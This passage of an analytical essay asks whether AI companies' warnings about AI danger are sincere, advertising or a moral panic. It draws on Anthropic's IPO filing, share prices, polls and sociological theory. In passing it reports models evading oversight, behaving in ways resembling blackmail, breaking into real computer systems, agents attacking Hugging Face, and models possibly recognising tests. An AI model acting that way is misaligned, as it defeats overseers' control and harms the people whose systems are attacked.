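The market reaction on September 14 is weaker evidence against the advertising account than it seems, because the two companies whose warnings mattered most, Anthropic and OpenAI, had no publicly traded shares. Nobody could see whether investors valued them more or less. SoftBank is the nearest substitute for OpenAI, but its shares had a separate reason to fall. Altman had said that weekend that OpenAI would probably not go public until 2027, so SoftBank would have to wait longer to cash in.

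Amodei's essay both warned that AI is dangerous and proposed slowing it down, and investors were also reacting to the proposal. His account of AI speeding up its own development could have made them more optimistic about the technology, while his plan to restrain it gave them a reason to expect fewer chip orders. The day's prices show only the combined effect. Share prices also can't show whether investors expect human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

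Other bad news arrived the same day. Oil rose to $105.68 a barrel after Saudi Arabia shut a pipeline, and the yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly reached 5 percent. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday at 88 percent. Higher rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including much of the AI industry. Oil prices eased later in the day, and APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) says this limited the losses. But oil and interest rates don't easily explain why chip makers' shares fell while those of their biggest customers rose, so the call for a slowdown probably moved prices.

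AI shares fell harder on December 4, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 8.1 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, was down 12 percent, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia was also in trouble that week over how some of its most advanced chips had ended up in China. Even so, the larger drop suggests that investors worry more about AI earning too little than about its makers slowing development.

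### Ninety-three pages of risks

On October 26 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the American public. Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. One was that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

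Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of IPOs. Anthropic told investors that its models were getting better at evading oversight and that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also warned that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

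Mills's article includes a word count of the risk sections in several technology companies' filings. Anthropic's had 69,800 words and Meta's had 15,600, but Meta filed in 2012, as Facebook. The second-longest, at 50,400 words, was from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and has no reputation for endangering humanity. Length is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a company thinks its product is. Anthropic's filing differed from the others in the subject of some of its warnings.

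American securities law gives every company a reason to list too many risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the filing left out an important fact that the rules required, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold its shares at $83. If a disaster it should have warned about had then cut the price to $50, buyers could have claimed up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion if everyone in the offering had sued. The company could reduce that sum by showing that something else had caused part of the fall. An extra paragraph of warnings costs almost nothing by comparison. The SEC discourages very long lists, but the main penalty for exceeding 15 pages is having to add a two-page summary.

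A company also takes a legal risk if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2023, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Facebook had described the misuse of its users' data this way. This legal risk gave Anthropic good reason to disclose that four of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

Anthropic's lawyers would have found it hard to leave extinction out of the filing, because Hubinger had published his estimate of its likelihood only seven weeks earlier. The filing's sentence on these risks, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full, reads as though they had such statements in mind. It begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", and says that AI could pose these risks if people develop or use it without proper safeguards.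 Anthropic reports that people are worried without stating that it shares the worry.

A company would have included such a sentence whether it sincerely feared extinction, used fear to sell shares, or thought the fear was nonsense but wanted to avoid lawsuits. Its presence is therefore very weak evidence of Anthropic's motives.

Anthropic's wording is slightly more informative, because the company had some choice in how it described the danger. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded after a close reading that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, played down the danger "quite a lot", and tried to sound like a normal business. In the filing's introduction, Anthropic wrote about faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. If its leaders had believed that talk of extinction attracts shareholders, they would presumably have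 included more of it in a document written for shareholders. But lawyers edit such documents heavily, and anyone could read more frightening warnings in Amodei's essays.

On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve itself, and the company's filing told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Amodei's September essay had named the same process as his first reason for wanting to slow down. Presenting one capability as both a danger and a selling point fits the critics' advertising account, but the company might also do this if self-improving AI really were both dangerous and profitable.

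Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the company had said little about the risks to everyone else. The complaint is fair, but it applies mostly to the law, which requires a company to describe the risks to people who buy its shares.

### The largest share sale in history

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its proposed range, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised $81.3 billion, more than any company had previously raised in an initial public offering. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and rose to $114.99, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, but closed at $97.

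| Date (2026) | Price per share | Reported value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| November 18 (offer) | $83 | About $1.5 trillion |
| November 19 (highest) | $114.99 | More than $2 trillion |
| November 19 (close) | $97 | $1.3 trillion |
| End of first week | Above $83 | $1.6 trillion |
| December 3 | $121 | About $2.2 trillion, if calculated like the first figure |

The two valuations differ because they count different numbers of shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) describes the $1.5 trillion as fully diluted, which means that it includes shares the company has promised but not yet issued. The $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) must leave out many of those shares, since the share price was higher by then.

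Years of warnings did not scare investors away. Two early backers, Menlo and Lightspeed, each held a stake worth $25 billion after Anthropic's first week of trading, according to *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026). This weakens the argument that company leaders must be sincere because their warnings hurt their business. It is much weaker evidence that the warnings helped the business. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025, which would attract investors to almost any company, and there is no otherwise identical company that kept quiet about danger to compare it with.

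The first-day price is hard to interpret for other reasons too. Some people had expected a valuation of $2 trillion. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, points to worries about the debt behind data centers, the election of lawmakers who had campaigned against building them, and a scandal at Nvidia that had led Huang to resign the week before. (Nvidia has since reinstated him.)

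Anthropic's shares rose 46 percent in the five days to December 3, according to the German article *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Amodei published his second essay on pacing AI during that period, on November 30. This is weak evidence that warnings work as advertising, because the shares were new and volatile and could have risen for many reasons. They had gained 34 percent at their first trade and lost more than half of that gain by evening. Now that the shares trade every working day, researchers could run a better test by comparing them with other AI shares in the hours after each warning, leaving out warnings that came with other news. They would need many such warnings to learn much from the pattern.

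Customers' reactions are harder to observe than shareholders'. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, but most of that quarter came before the September warnings. Anthropic told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon might lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, but that doesn't show how customers respond to warnings that AI might kill everyone.

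### What the public makes of the warners

Polls suggest Americans can take the danger seriously without trusting the people who build AI. In a July 2023 YouGov survey of voters for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, 86 percent thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and 82 percent did not trust technology executives to regulate it. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

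Neither poll measured whether people think executives mean their warnings. A person might distrust Altman to regulate himself and still think his fear is sincere. Both polls also predate the events of September 2026, when the public heard far more from the warners and their critics. Sunil quotes a post in which President Trump wrote that Amodei was "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Opinions about Amodei's motives may now follow party loyalty, so a new poll should report results separately for each party's voters.

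A poll question that makes people choose between "sincere" and "self-serving" leaves out anyone who thinks a leader is both. It would be better to ask separately whether a leader believes his warning and whether his company gains from it. The poll should also ask about former staff and independent scientists, to find out whether the public distinguishes Hinton from Altman.

### Testing the effect of a warning

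An experiment can isolate a warning's effect on buyers, unlike polls or share prices. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction measured how much headlines worried people, but not what they would buy.

Research on other products shows that a warning can increase sales. In 2013 the psychologists Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope showed smokers an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes, with or without a health warning. The warning reduced purchases among smokers who expected delivery the next day but increased them among those who expected to wait three months. The researchers argued that a warning makes an advertisement seem more honest, and that people think less about side effects when the product is still far off.

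The builders' worst fears are also about the future, so their warnings might build trust in a similar way. But under the advertising account, the danger also persuades people that the product is powerful. An experiment with cigarettes can't test that, because the smokers already knew what cigarettes do.

In an experiment on AI, researchers could recruit people who choose software for their employers. Everyone would see the same model, price and test scores, plus one of five statements from the company, assigned at random.

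| Statement from the company | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| None | What people think of the model on its test scores alone |
| "This is our most capable model" | The effect of an ordinary boast |
| "Models like this could soon escape human control" | Whether danger persuades people better than a boast |
| "This model sometimes leaks customers' data" | Whether admitting any fault makes the company seem honest |
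| The warning about control, with a call for the industry to slow down | The effect of the call itself, which was mixed with everything else on September 14 |

Participants would rate how capable the model is and how much they trust the company. They would then divide a real budget between this model and a competitor's, since people often say they would buy things that they don't. If 20% of participants normally chose the model, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to reliably detect an increase to 25%.

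If the advertising account is right, the warning about control should raise both capability ratings and purchases more than the boast does. If it raised only the ratings, the account would be wrong about customers but might still be right about investors, whom the researchers should test separately. They could also vary the speaker. It would be surprising if a chief executive's warning sold more software than a former employee's, because the former employee has less to gain.

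## Whether the panic models can be revised to fit

Sociologists began revising the theory of moral panic before today's leading AI companies existed. A 1995 revision accounts for accused people who answer back and businesses that profit from outrage, and a 2001 revision separates fears about technology from fears about delinquents. Luccioni and LaCroix proposed a third in November 2026, specifically for AI. A fourth would extend the theory of threat inflation from governments to companies. Each covers something about the builders' warnings that Cohen's original sequence leaves out, but a revision explains little unless some possible event would count against it.

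### Ungar: risks without a folk devil

Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that anxieties about environmental and biological dangers were displacing the older scares about deviants. In a moral panic, powerful people define the problem and blame a recognizable group. In Ungar's newer kind of scare, as Cavanagh explains in *Taxonomies of anxiety* (2007), alarm more often comes from below and is directed at the powerful. Scientists supply many of the claims, but protesters, companies and officials argue over them and nobody can settle the matter. Blame shifts unpredictably and tends to end up on the routine practices of large organizations. Ungar's example was nuclear power, where the public distrusted the officials whom people usually believe in a moral panic.

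Blame for the attack on Hugging Face shifted in a similar way. The agents belonged to OpenAI, but Amodei treated the attack as a problem for the whole industry, and Newport blamed the decision to build such agents at all. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" software made a company's security failure look like a quirk of the technology. President Trump and the Chinese government blamed the people raising the alarm. The blame never fell on a powerless group like the Mods and Rockers.

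Ungar's account poorly predicts who starts the alarm. Protests against data centers start at the grassroots, as the account predicts, but the warnings of extinction come largely from chief executives and Turing Award winners. Cohen's theory at least predicts that prominent people will lead. The alarm about AI therefore combines the technical disputes and shifting blame of the risks Ungar describes with the prominent spokesmen of a moral panic.

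Cavanagh found a similar mixture when she applied Ungar's distinctions to British newspaper coverage of the internet between 1995 and 2000. The scare had an obvious folk devil, the pedophile in the chat room. Yet in August 1996 The Observer named two people and said their internet services made them "key links in the international paedophile chain", and The Telegraph blamed countries such as Holland and Sweden for permitting child pornography. Journalists made many of the early claims, then police and government sources took over, and pressure groups joined later. Cavanagh concluded that "risk" and "moral panic" are two ways of framing the same anxieties. Sean Hier had made a related objection in 2003, that disputes about risk tend to become moral disputes. Coxon's accusation that two companies are gambling with people's lives is an example.

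Ungar's account would be hard to defend if blame stopped shifting from one target to another. Suppose that after a serious accident the press, the public and legislators all blamed one company, and still blamed it years later when other companies had similar accidents. That company would be an ordinary folk devil, except that it would be unusually rich.

The most radical part of Ungar's revision is the claim that nobody can measure whether alarm about a future harm is in proportion to it, so it makes no sense to call the alarm exaggerated. If he is right, sociologists can't say whether the fear of AI is a panic or justified.

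This goes too far, because people can check many forecasts. Coxon's warning that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 has a date on it, and biologists learned within a few years that recombinant DNA was safer than they had feared. Extinction is harder. Imagine someone who thinks it equally likely that the true risk over a decade is 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If humanity survives the decade, the chance that the higher figure was right becomes

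$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.999} \approx 0.47$$

Ten years of survival would barely change her mind. She would learn more from smaller events in that time, such as companies succeeding or failing to stop their agents from attacking strangers. Ungar was right that people can't compare the alarm with a harm that has already happened, but they can compare it with evidence of this kind.

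### McRobbie and Thornton: outrage as publicity

The boys whom magistrates fined in 1964 had no way to reply to the national newspapers. Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued that by 1995 people in their position often did. Specialist magazines took their side, pressure groups spoke for them, and experts disputed the alarming claims. In a passage that Critcher quotes, McRobbie and Thornton therefore called it "impossible to rely on the old models with their stages and cycles".

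Their other argument was about business, and their example was acid house, a style of dance music. As Garland recounts it, acid house record producers did their utmost to provoke a panic about the drug Ecstasy for the free publicity. He places them in a tradition of shocking parents that runs from Bill Haley and Elvis Presley through the Sex Pistols to Marilyn Manson. In 1977 the BBC refused to play the Sex Pistols' "God Save the Queen", and the record still reached number two in the British charts. Adults' outrage over the dangers of the music works as advertising here because teenagers learn from it that adults hate the music.

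This revision easily covers the builders who reject the alarm. Huang, LeCun and Ng can readily get their views heard, and a16z has spent heavily on politicians who share its view. Garland thinks that when the accused can fight back, a panic may turn into a *culture war*, a conflict between social groups of roughly equal strength, as happened over same-sex marriage. Some of the argument about AI fits this description, with Trump dismissing the danger and Sanders demanding a pause. But Steve Bannon and Susan Rice signed the same call to ban superintelligence, so the sides don't yet match the usual political divisions.

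The music business is a weaker comparison for AI builders who warn about AI. A record producer wants other people to condemn the record and doesn't have to say that it will harm anyone, whereas Amodei himself warns that AI could do harm. The producer also frightens parents to sell to their children, while an AI company's warnings reach the same office managers and officials it hopes to sell to. Amodei has also drafted a law that would let the government stop AI training, and no record label has drafted one that would let the government stop it from recording.

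Evidence of how AI companies plan their warnings could refute the idea that they court outrage. If internal messages showed a company trying to calm the public before each warning, or delaying a warning because it might cause alarm, the company would be behaving quite unlike the acid house producers. Messages in which staff welcomed angry headlines would support the comparison.

McRobbie also argued that journalists now produce panics routinely, which some theorists think has left the public too weary to respond. If so, the warnings about AI should have lost their force by now. In *Social media and moral panics*, Walsh (2020) concluded instead that social media on balance intensify alarm. The enormous reach of Coxon's posts supports Walsh on how widely alarm spreads, but it doesn't show how many of the people who saw the posts believed them.

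### Luccioni and LaCroix: the inverted panic

Luccioni and LaCroix describe two departures from Cohen. First, the panic is inverted because the industry's own leaders and investors raise the alarm. Second, the devil people fear is a "fictional, hyper-capable, anthropomorphic projection of commercial software products", whereas Cohen's folk devils were human beings on the margins of society.

They then explain how the companies gain from alarm. It advertises the product and supports rules that may burden small competitors, and it also gives people in the industry more authority. If AI is an unprecedented threat that only specialists understand, questions about energy, infrastructure and working conditions begin to look like engineering problems, and voters have less say in them. Fear of a machine with a will of its own also draws attention away from the company that built it and connected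 it to the internet.

Unlike the older models, this one puts the builders' warnings at its center. But to call the alarm a panic, Luccioni and LaCroix have to show that it exceeds the danger, and they mostly assume that it does. The only evidence they offer in their discussion of panic is research suggesting that early fears about AI companions, the chatbots that people use as friends or partners, were often exaggerated. Even if they were, a study of lonely people and chatbots is not evidence about whether a more capable system would escape human control.

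Their point about responsibility is better. OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and calling the agents rogue should not excuse the company. But a company's negligence doesn't make its product less dangerous. Drivers have as much reason to avoid a bridge made unsafe by an engineer's carelessness as one that is unsafe for unknown reasons.

A company's profit from a warning also doesn't show that the warning is exaggerated. IBM builds quantum computers, warns that they may one day break widely used encryption, and sells services that protect against this. The warning is still sound, because the mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 how a large enough quantum computer could break such encryption.

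The inverted model also leaves out many of the people who warn. Luccioni and LaCroix mention in their introduction that some of the field's most revered researchers fear an existential risk, but they explain the panic only in terms of executives, chief scientists and investors. Bengio has no AI company to promote. Kokotajlo expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he refused to promise OpenAI his silence. A theory that attributes the alarm to financial gain also has to explain why people like them warn.

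Luccioni and LaCroix have a good reply, which is that a warning can serve a company whatever the speaker intends. They argue that even well-meaning critics and protesters spread the industry's hype when they treat AI as a single powerful agent. Coxon could be an example. When he accused Anthropic of recklessness, ten weeks before it sold its stock, he also told an enormous audience that the company was racing towards superintelligence, which an investor might have taken as a reason to buy.

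The reply defends the model against Coxon by turning it into a claim about effects. The model then needs evidence of those effects, which share prices have not clearly provided. The reply also doesn't support another of their claims, that industry elites have "actively cultivated and weaponised" the alarm, because that claim is about intentions, and people can advertise something without intending to.

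The alarm could also hurt the companies. Luccioni and LaCroix list places that have temporarily halted data center construction, including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand. They attribute the opposition to strain on land, power and water. If surveys found that fear of extinction was an important reason people supported these halts, the alarm would be doing the industry serious harm.

Amodei's call to slow down is another difficulty. Luccioni and LaCroix write that technology elites warn of disaster while demanding capital, subsidized energy and looser environmental rules so that they can build faster than China. They cite "We Must Pace the Frontier" for its promise of economic growth, but it mainly asked everyone to go slower. Asking requires little sacrifice, so this doesn't refute them. But if Congress passed the speed limit on self-improvement that Amodei has proposed, and Anthropic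 kept defending it after it cut the company's profits, it would be hard to maintain that alarm serves the company.

### Threat inflation by companies

The point about insiders' authority resembles Kaufmann's account of the Iraq war, in which officials published the secret evidence that helped them and asked to be trusted because of the evidence they kept secret. Companies can do this too. Garland cites John Mueller's 2006 book *Overblown*, whose subtitle already blamed "Politicians and the Terror Industry" for inflating threats to national security. AI companies would still be a new case, because they warn about their own products while the terror industry sold protection against other people's bombs, but extending the account from officials to businesses is a small step.

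Selective publication can mislead even when every published fact is true. Suppose one company sees alarming behavior in 6 of 200 tests of its model, another sees it in 60 of 200, and each publishes 6 cases. The public reads the same report from both, although the second model misbehaves ten times as often. To tell the models apart, readers need to know how many tests each company ran, how it chose them, and how many went well.

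Kaufmann's signs of inflation also help here. One is demanding better evidence for reassuring conclusions than for frightening ones. In January 2003 Donald Rumsfeld, the Defense Secretary, said that the inspectors' failure to find new evidence of weapons could itself be evidence that Iraq wasn't cooperating. AI researchers sometimes reason similarly. They count a model as dangerous if it misbehaves in a test, but suspect that it recognized the test if it behaves well. That suspicion is reasonable when somebody has separately measured how often the model can tell a test from real use. Without that measurement, no result could reassure anyone, and the argument is as circular as Rumsfeld's.

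Another sign is assuming the worst about several unrelated questions. Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months holds only if the next swarm is much more capable, misbehaves as the last one did, and outpaces the people defending computers against it. All three could happen, but each needs its own evidence. Elsewhere Amodei is optimistic, as when he argues that careful companies can build AI safely.

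The comparison with Iraq weakens once outsiders can check the companies' claims. The British government's AI Security Institute and several outside security firms independently checked Claude Mythos's abilities. Ordinary Americans in 2002 had no such way to check the government's claims about aluminum tubes. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would provide a stronger check if they can publish their findings and don't depend on the companies for their pay.

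Rival companies provide another kind of check, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train similar models and can tell when a competitor's claim is implausible. President Bush's critics had no intelligence service of their own to test his claims. OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed the warning about Mythos as marketing, though OpenAI later restricted similar models.

Before the invasion of Iraq, the government's centrifuge specialists were less alarmed than the politicians, whereas the best-known dissenters at AI companies, such as Coxon and Hubinger, are more alarmed than their employers. If the companies were inflating the danger, at least some departing researchers would probably reveal that the private evidence was milder than the public warnings. But researchers who think the danger is inflated may have less reason to resign, so the lack of such disclosures is only weak evidence against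 inflation.

Published incident reports are harder to fit into the theory. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems, they admitted faults that regulators could investigate and victims could sue over. The victims also had their own records, so they could contradict a false account. A company that only wanted to frighten people could have described a dangerous test result without admitting that it had lost control of anything. Still, companies decide how to describe an incident, and outsiders may never hear about incidents that affect only the company's own computers.

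Evaluators with full access could settle much of this by comparing each public warning with the evidence the company had at the time. If the internal evidence were regularly less worrying than the warnings, the company would be inflating the threat. If the evidence were at least as worrying, the theory would fail for that company, even if the company had benefited from the publicity.

### What would not be a panic

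Few people caught up in a moral panic call it one. Garland observes that outsiders apply the term to play down the alarm. Sociologists who used it in the 1960s were telling respectable society to relax, because the problem was smaller than it seemed and nobody was doing much wrong. People then came to use the phrase routinely against their opponents in public argument. In March 2007 Garland told an audience at the British Academy that his Google search for it had returned 1,230,000 entries. Andreessen was also playing down the alarm when he called the fear of AI a full-blown moral panic.

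The revisions make the label much easier to apply. Between them, the old and new models now cover almost anything that could happen.

| What happens | Model that covers it |
|---|---|
| Outsiders raise the alarm and the accused cannot reply | Cohen's original sequence |
| The accused reply, or use the outrage to sell | McRobbie and Thornton |
| Many groups argue and the blame keeps moving | Ungar |
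| The makers raise the alarm themselves | Luccioni and LaCroix |
| Someone asks for trust on the strength of secret evidence | Threat inflation |

Each model rules something out when a researcher uses it alone, but that limit disappears when the researcher picks a model to fit the speaker. If outsiders' alarm is a panic and makers' alarm is an inverted panic, no speaker could be evidence against the theory.

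One remedy is to specify in advance when makers will warn. They might do so, for instance, when the harm lies in the future, nobody can yet sue them for it, and investors are paying for what the product may become. IBM's warnings about quantum computers fit this rule. The oil companies don't contradict it, because although the danger they denied lay mostly in the future, they earned their money from present sales. But anyone can choose conditions that fit known cases. A better test would come if courts began to hold AI companies liable for serious harm and most of the companies' value came to rest on products they already sold. Their leaders should then stop warning, and the rule would be wrong if they warned more instead.

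Critcher defends the panic models on more modest grounds. He calls moral panic an *ideal type*, a simplified pattern meant to help a researcher begin an analysis, not complete it. An ideal type can be unhelpful but not false. *Moral Panic and Social Theory*, an article that takes up this view, adds that few researchers have used recent social theory to look beyond the pattern.

Goode, who helped write one of the standard definitions, thinks critics reject the concept by the wrong criteria. He points to stereotyping, sensational anecdotes and bogus claims in the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s. A reader can look for these in coverage of AI without first deciding how dangerous AI is. Newport's headline falsely accused Anthropic of threatening to kill billions of people, but Maxwell's made Hubinger's estimate sound milder than it was. Such distortions make a report unreliable, but a real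 danger can attract bad reporting too.

British criminologists learned this in the 1970s and 1980s. Many on the left had dismissed the fear of crime as a media-driven panic while recorded crime kept rising. According to Garland, by the end of the 1970s a group that included Jock Young, possibly the first scholar to use "moral panic" in print, had turned against this habit and urged their colleagues to take crime seriously.

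Sympathy also affects whether scholars call a reaction a panic. Six months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a journalist asked several leading scholars of moral panic, including Goode, whether the reaction was one. They declined to call it that, although they noted that it fitted the model in most respects. Garland thinks they were partly unsure of the danger but mainly unwilling to voice skepticism amid so much grief. Within a few years, other scholars did call it a panic. Nobody is yet grieving for victims of superintelligence, so scholars may feel freer to dismiss the alarm about it than they would after a disaster.

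Garland also finds that sociologists have no developed category for a reaction that fits the problem. Cohen described overreaction in his work on panic and underreaction in his later work on *denial*, in which people refuse to acknowledge something terrible. With only these two terms, a sociologist can say that Bengio is panicking and Huang is in denial, but not that either is reacting reasonably. Yet calling a reaction excessive requires some idea of what a reasonable one would be. For AI, that requires an estimate of the danger, and none of the four revisions provides one.

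The criminologist Philip Jenkins, who had written several books about moral panics, made such an estimate for another technology. Around 2000 he set out to show that child pornography on the internet was one more exaggerated menace. After looking at how much of it there was, he wrote, "I was wrong," and published a book warning that the problem was real and neglected. The panic model had given him a hypothesis, and he discovered it was false only because he examined the thing people feared.
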